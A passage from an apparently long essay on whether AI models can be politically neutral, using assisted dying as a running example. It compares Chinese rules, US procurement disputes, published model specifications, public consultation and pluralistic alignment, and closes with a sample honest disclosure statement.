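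In 2024, guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this into tests. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether, and the model has to discuss some political topics in an acceptable way.

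These rules do not attempt neutrality of aim, but they are public, so a Chinese company that follows them need not pretend that its model has no official values. That is more candid than calling a one-sided list of objections "ideological neutrality". The Chinese rules are also far more restrictive, because they cover services for the general public, whereas the American order applies to what the government buys, and companies can sell other models to everyone else. Users can't learn from a published rule which facts a particular answer has left out, and people abroad who use a Chinese model may never have heard of the rules.

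### A biased model and a misleading claim

Much of the American dispute mixes up two questions: whether a model can be neutral, and whether a company misled people by saying that it was. Moriarty makes a similar distinction when he points out that the Commission's legal argument covers statements *about* AI models and not statements *by* them. The answers can differ, as four imaginary assistants show:

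| | The company describes it honestly | The company misleads customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Surveys the views on assisted dying** | Sold as an even-handed guide | Sold as a strict guide to Catholic teaching |
| **Argues for legalisation** | Sold as a campaign group's assistant | Sold as an even-handed guide |

The campaign group deceives nobody with its partisan assistant, while the company behind the supposed guide to Catholic teaching cheats its customers even though the guide is even-handed. The argument that no model is strictly neutral would not excuse either misleading company. Proof that a model favours one side would not by itself show that its company had deceived anyone.

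The distinction is easiest to apply when a company has made an explicit claim. The Commission also wants to rely on implied claims, but it has little evidence for them. The three groups note that it cites no survey of what users expect, and that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models they judged, so many of them may not expect neutrality. Moriarty adds that in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray out fuel, the Commission refused to treat a company's mere silence as deceptive because that would expand deception "virtually without limits".

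When a company calls its model "neutral", a reasonable customer is more likely to think that the company tries not to take sides than that the model favours no view at all. By the stricter standard, every company that used the word would be misleading its customers. On the more likely reading, a company could keep its promise even if its model had a slight lean that nobody had noticed. It would be harder to excuse a company that kept advertising its model as neutral after its own tests had found a strong lean.

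The remedies differ as well. A company that wrongly advertised its assistant as neutral can stop making the claim and leave the assistant as it is. A court can require this without deciding how an assistant should discuss assisted dying. A company whose contract requires a neutral model doesn't have that option. If it and the agency disagree about whether an answer that surveys different views is neutral enough, somebody has to rule on what neutrality requires.

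## What can a developer honestly claim instead?

Unless a contract requires a neutral model, a company can stop calling its model neutral. It could publish the values it trains for, disclose how it turned ratings into a model, consult the public, build an assistant that represents several views, or hold the assistant to the norms of a particular job. It could also give different parts of the rating work to different people. Each of these supports a narrower claim than "our model is neutral", and each still requires value judgments that the company has to defend.

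### Published values

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and trains Claude on it, while OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents, so any claim about what they contain should include a date.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on both sides of deep disagreements. It wants Claude, by default, to give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and not volunteer opinions on heated political topics. If a user asks for Claude's view, Claude may decline to share it while admitting to having one. Anthropic wants this reticence mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous,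 such as the ethics of abortion.

In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an "objective point of view" by default and not to pursue an agenda of their own. They should generally describe the significant perspectives on moral questions without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for questions that conflict with fundamental human rights, so a model asked whether slavery is ever justified should say that it is wrong.

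Both policies would probably lead an assistant to survey the views on assisted dying, but the companies use different tests to separate contested questions from settled ones. Anthropic asks whether reasonable people disagree, and OpenAI's exception depends on human rights. OpenAI's test is hard to apply to assisted dying, because opponents appeal to the right to life and supporters to the right to decide what happens to one's own body.

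Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its model is free of values. Anthropic treats neutrality as a norm of Claude's job and says openly that it wants Claude to care about honesty and other people's welfare. OpenAI uses the stronger word "objective", but it openly makes an exception for human rights, which is a moral commitment.

A developer with a document like this can truthfully say "we train our assistant to survey the main views on assisted dying and not to give a verdict". The document is evidence of that aim if it is specific enough. Coyne observes that the principles in a constitution usually reveal some of the company's own preferences, whereas an instruction to raters such as "avoid harmfulness" is too vague to reveal any. Dung makes a similar complaint about a set of principles that defines an ethical system as one that upholds "universally acknowledged norms". Nobody could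 learn from that phrase how a system should discuss assisted dying. "Respect human dignity" would be no better, because both sides of the debate claim to do so.

A company can publish an admirable document and still release a lopsided model, but a published default lets testers measure the failure. Suppose a company promises that its assistant will withhold verdicts, and testers ask it 200 questions about assisted dying. If the assistant gives a verdict on 30 of them, it has broken the promise 15% of the time. The same result would prove nothing if the company had promised only a "thoughtful" assistant.

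### How the ratings became a model

A list of principles doesn't show a customer who rated the answers or what the company did when raters disagreed. Dung wants alignment researchers to state their important value assumptions, point out which ones are controversial and work out which results depend on them. He borrows the philosopher Rune Nyrup's definition of transparency, which requires that the right audience can get, understand and use the information, and that the people providing it know their own values well enough to put them into words.

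Dung is writing about research papers, but the same standard works for products. Besides how it selected and overruled its raters, a developer could publish the raters' full instructions, the aggregation rule, and what the result would have been under another rule. With the 100 raters who split 51 to 49, for example, majority rule favoured declining, while Borda count favoured a survey of views. Customers could then see that the developer's choice of rule mattered more than the raters' opinions.

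"We used Borda count" would be an open disclosure but not a very comprehensible one, while "We preferred an answer that few raters disliked to one that a slim majority liked best" would be both open and comprehensible. Nyrup's last condition is the hardest to meet, because an engineer who chose β to keep training stable may not know that the choice affected how often the assistant discusses assisted dying.

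Nyrup also distinguishes the values that motivated a decision from the decision's effects on things people value. A developer might tell raters to reward humility because it worries about overconfident medical advice. Disclosing that motive would be honest, but users would also want to know whether the instruction made the assistant hedge about the law on assisted dying.

Fisher and colleagues propose a *political nutrition label* for models. It would break down a model's political leanings instead of giving one overall score, perhaps with separate results for economic issues, social issues and attitudes to the establishment. It could also describe the training data and the people who rated and tested the model. Each country and language would have its own label, since a model's leanings may differ between them. This breakdown would be useful for assisted dying, because a free-market libertarian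 may support legalisation while a socialist disability campaigner opposes it, and a single left-right score would hide that.

Fisher and colleagues accept that choosing what goes on the label is a political decision. Governments could require labels, as the United States does for food, but a ruling party might then demand a measure of how much each model supports its leader. Independent civil-society groups would be harder for a government to control, but they have little money and would usually need companies to cooperate.

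It is doubtful whether a label would stop a model from influencing people. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment led by Jillian Fisher and report that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler label and put the result in their title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Neither experiment tested a nutrition label. People who notice a bias for themselves may differ from people who are told about it, and knowing that an AI wrote something is different from knowing which way the AI leans. A proper test would show the label to a random half of a model's users and compare how much each half's opinions changed.

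Labels could also encourage people to choose an assistant that agrees with them. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views, but note that a user could instead choose one with the opposite bias to hear the other side.

This evidence is a good reason not to rely on disclosure to protect users from influence. Disclosure is still useful because journalists can check it and customers can refuse to buy. A company that prominently discloses its assistant's lean can truthfully claim to have told users about it, but can't claim that telling them will keep them from being swayed.

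### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a language model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers kept statements with broad support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the resulting statements as principles. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

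About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotyping than the other model on a standard test. The two models did about as well as each other at language and mathematics, and had similar political leanings.

Anthropic kept the final say over its products. It did not adopt the public's constitution for Claude, but it later added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

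OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings, then compared the rankings with those the Model Spec implied. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, staff proposed changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

In Coyne's terms, a model that applies principles written by an outside body extends that body's judgment instead of the company's. That describes Anthropic's experimental model fairly well, although the researchers edited the principles. OpenAI's project collected public opinions, which staff were free to reject. Neither company gave the public binding authority over its main product. OpenAI can therefore say that it consulted people and changed its policy in specific ways, but not that the public decided the policy.

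The organisers also choose whom to ask. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the only participatory constitution they could find involved only US citizens. And they choose how much agreement a principle needs. Suppose 80% of participants belong to opinion group A and 20% to group B, and they vote on three statements:

| Statement | Support in group A | Support in group B | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
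| Explain the main arguments on both sides | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Give a verdict on assisted dying when a user asks | 60% | 25% | 53% |
| Never help anyone argue for assisted dying | 15% | 70% | 26% |

If a statement needs a simple majority, the assistant will give verdicts. If it needs a majority in both groups, only the statement about explaining both sides passes. The second rule protects group B but also lets it block something most people want.

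A rule that keeps only what everyone accepts tends to remove the most contested subjects. If none of the participants' statements about assisted dying pass, the model's behaviour on that subject will depend on its pre-training text and the staff's decisions. However, people who disagree about assisted dying may still agree on how an assistant should handle their disagreement. Stray and colleagues' study of balanced answers found this kind of agreement on several American issues, and the public's emphasis on impartiality in Anthropic's project suggests the same.

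Quick votes may also record opinions that people would change if they learned more. Dung suggests citizens' panels, in which a large, representative group hears from experts and then deliberates. A panel on assisted dying could spend several days listening to hospice doctors, patients and disability campaigners. Dung doesn't think a panel should have complete control, because the public can be wrong and a liberal society should leave private citizens some room to act on their own values. He wants public opinion to inform researchers and constrain them modestly, alongside criticism from ethicists and other experts.

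A company could easily use that flexibility to adopt whatever it already wanted and call the result democratic. It can address this suspicion by publishing every proposal, including the ones it rejected, and explaining each decision. Readers can then see whether the rejected proposals all favour one side of, for example, the assisted dying debate.

### Representing several views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to represent more than one view. One of these, *Overton pluralism*, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

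| Form | What happens when users ask about assisted dying | What a developer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every answer covers the range of reasonable views | "It presents the main reasonable views" |
| Steerable | A user who asks for a Catholic or a utilitarian perspective gets it | "It can argue from the perspective you choose" |
| Distributional | Answers vary as opinions do in a particular population | "Its answers match those of Canadian adults in 2026" |

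These forms can conflict. If 60% of a population supports assisted dying and 40% opposes it, a distributional model should support it in 60% of its answers. An Overton model gives everyone the same overview of reasonable views, so it can't match that distribution. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard post-training makes models worse at matching the distribution of views in a population. This fits the overconfidence that Santurkar and colleagues found in a model trained on human feedback.

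Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll better than it suits a patient who asks only once.

Steerable pluralism fits what people say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, for instance by adding "unless explicitly requested by the user". About 12% wanted some kind of customisation, while about 1% explicitly rejected it. An assistant could, for example, describe the different views on assisted dying by default and argue for one when asked.

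The developer still has to decide what users may not change. Of the 11% of participants who brought up safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, sometimes as censorship. One participant wrote that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. Most developers would still refuse to provide such details, and they may be right, but they can't say that all their users agree.

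A model asked for a group's perspective may also produce a caricature. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) distinguishes between models that copy a group's vocabulary, models that match its average opinions, and models that reproduce how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree among themselves. Only the last kind would seriously simulate their judgment. He suggests testing models on people with mixed allegiances. Asked to speak as a disabled woman who supports assisted dying, a poor model might recite the arguments of disabled campaigners who oppose it. Even a good simulation wouldn't give disabled people a say, and Neuman calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" to use one instead of consulting them.

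### A view from everywhere

Neuman also suggests, more ambitiously, that a language model might approach impartiality by combining the standpoints of people of many classes and religions, whose writing it has learned from. He calls this a "view from everywhere". Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race, sex or religion. Critics doubt that anyone can really set these aside, but a language model has no class or religion of its own.

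He presents this as a hypothesis and gives four possible reasons why a model might sound impartial:

- It reasons as Rawls recommends, protecting basic liberties and the worst-off whoever they are.
- It averages the opinions in its training text.
- It repeats the norms of educated, English-speaking professionals and institutions.
- Post-training rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion.

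All four could produce the same calm paragraph about assisted dying. To tell them apart, Neuman would give a model the same dilemma several times, first with no assigned identity, then as a rich or poor person, and then without being told which person it will be. He would also invent societies with unfamiliar groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and check whether the model's decision changes when familiar names replace them. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help show where any apparent impartiality came from.

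A model could pass these tests and still need a contested principle to reach a decision. Neuman notes that Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but reached different conclusions. Suppose a law on assisted dying affects 50 patients who want to die and 5 people who would feel pressured into it. The numbers below are invented measures of how well their lives go, from 0 to 10.

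| Law | The 50 patients | The five under pressure | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Legalisation | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 55 would choose legalisation if they followed Harsanyi and maximised the average. Someone who gave priority to the worst-off would choose the ban. (Rawls's own theory doesn't settle the matter this mechanically. He was one of six philosophers who urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a right to assisted suicide in cases it decided in 1997.)

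The training text doesn't give everyone an equal voice either. Literate, wealthy and well-connected people write more of it, and outsiders write much of the text about marginalised groups. A developer could add more writing by disabled people, but it would have to decide how much. Neuman asks whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and concludes that "there is no neutral answer".

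A developer that ran Neuman's tests could claim that its assistant gives the same answer about assisted dying whether the patient is rich or poor. That would be worth knowing, but it would be a much smaller claim than saying the assistant represents everyone's views. Neuman thinks such systems should only advise and leave decisions to accountable institutions and the people affected.

### The norms of a job

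People expect a librarian to help readers find books she disagrees with, and they don't need to share her opinions to judge whether she is doing it well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want developers to train each AI system to meet standards that suit its social role. They argue that raters already apply something like such standards when they mark responses as helpful or harmless.

One proposal sets several standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should recognize that it doesn't fully know what the user wants. When neither option is clearly better, it should help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It should respect the user's values, leave room for them to change and avoid manipulating the user. It should also respect other people, which may mean refusing to help the user harm them.

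Suppose a dying patient is torn between a few more weeks with her children and an earlier death with less pain. Under these standards, the assistant would explain what each option involves and help her think about what matters to her, without recommending one. A campaign group's writing assistant serves a different purpose, so it could reasonably argue for legalising assisted dying in every speech it drafts. Either developer could publish its assistant's standards and claim that the assistant meets them.

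People can accept these standards without agreeing about assisted dying, but they still have to agree about what assistants are for. A user who thinks of an assistant as a friend may expect a frank opinion, while one who thinks of it as a librarian may not. People who disagree about assisted dying can also apply the standards differently. Someone who considers the practice murder sees a serious harm rather than a hard choice between two reasonable options, so the rule about respecting other people would seem to require the assistant to refuse.

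Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by each kind of AI system should negotiate its standards. They prefer this to maximising everyone's combined preferences, partly because it doesn't depend on any developer being unusually benevolent. Self-interested groups can accept common rules because all of them benefit, much as drivers benefit from traffic laws.

A real negotiation could favour whoever has the most power, though, and a technology company has far more than a hospice patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss ways to protect weaker parties, such as giving extra weight to the people most affected or to whoever objects most strongly. These work less well when it is unclear who would be harmed. On assisted dying, for example, a patient in pain and a disabled person who fears being pressured into it could both claim priority. A developer that uses this approach should therefore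 publish the resulting standards, who took part in the negotiation and which objections remained.

### Different raters for different questions

Coyne's proposal to divide the rating work among staff, experts and the public would let a company make several modest claims instead of a single large one. He defends leaving style to the staff, arguing that the company owns the product and has a reputation to protect.

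Coyne would also send questions about what is offensive to people who can represent or report a community's standards. Whether "assisted suicide" is an offensive term depends on how people in a particular community hear it, so a lawyer's opinion would be of little use. Some disputes are harder to assign, such as Coyne's example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks that whether to answer or refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A representative body could then vote to withhold a well-established fact, which seems a serious drawback. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the public decide which value judgments the assistant makes, but not whether it answers factual questions.

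Coyne answers the objection about cost by saying that companies are spending a growing share of their computing budgets on post-training, and that some already collect separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. He also cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than a single overall judgment.

The company, rather than the lawyers or the public, then has to decide how much each group's scores count. Suppose lawyers give a survey of views on assisted dying 0.90 for accuracy, because it contains a small mistake about the law, and give a refusal 1.00, because it makes no legal claims. The public gives the survey 0.56 and the refusal 0.44. If accuracy counts for half of the total, the survey wins by 0.73 to 0.72. If accuracy counts for 60%, the refusal wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

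Coyne points out that a single overall score also contains weights, which are harder to see. With separate ratings, the company can publish the weights. It could also treat accuracy as a minimum standard, correct the mistake in the survey and then follow the public's preference. Either way, it can say who decided each part of the assistant's behaviour.

### Rewriting the claim

A customer who reads "our model is neutral" has no way of knowing which sense of the word the company means or how to check it. A better statement would name the people the company asked, the procedure it followed, what the assistant does by default and any lean the company has found. It should also admit who made the final decision. For an imaginary developer whose assistant surveys the views on assisted dying, the statement could look like this:

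> We train our assistant to explain the main arguments on both sides, and not to give a verdict, when you ask whether assisted dying is wrong. Some people on each side consider the question settled and will disagree with this policy. In March 2026, we asked 1,000 randomly selected Canadian adults to choose between this policy and declining to answer. Each person had one vote, we excluded nobody for their opinions, and 56% chose this policy. Our staff wrote the two options and made the final decision. We have not consulted people in other countries. In our tests in English, the assistant wrote equally detailed essays for both sides. When we limited its answers to 30 words, 12% gave only the case for legalisation and 4% gave only the case against. The assistant's answers may influence your opinion.
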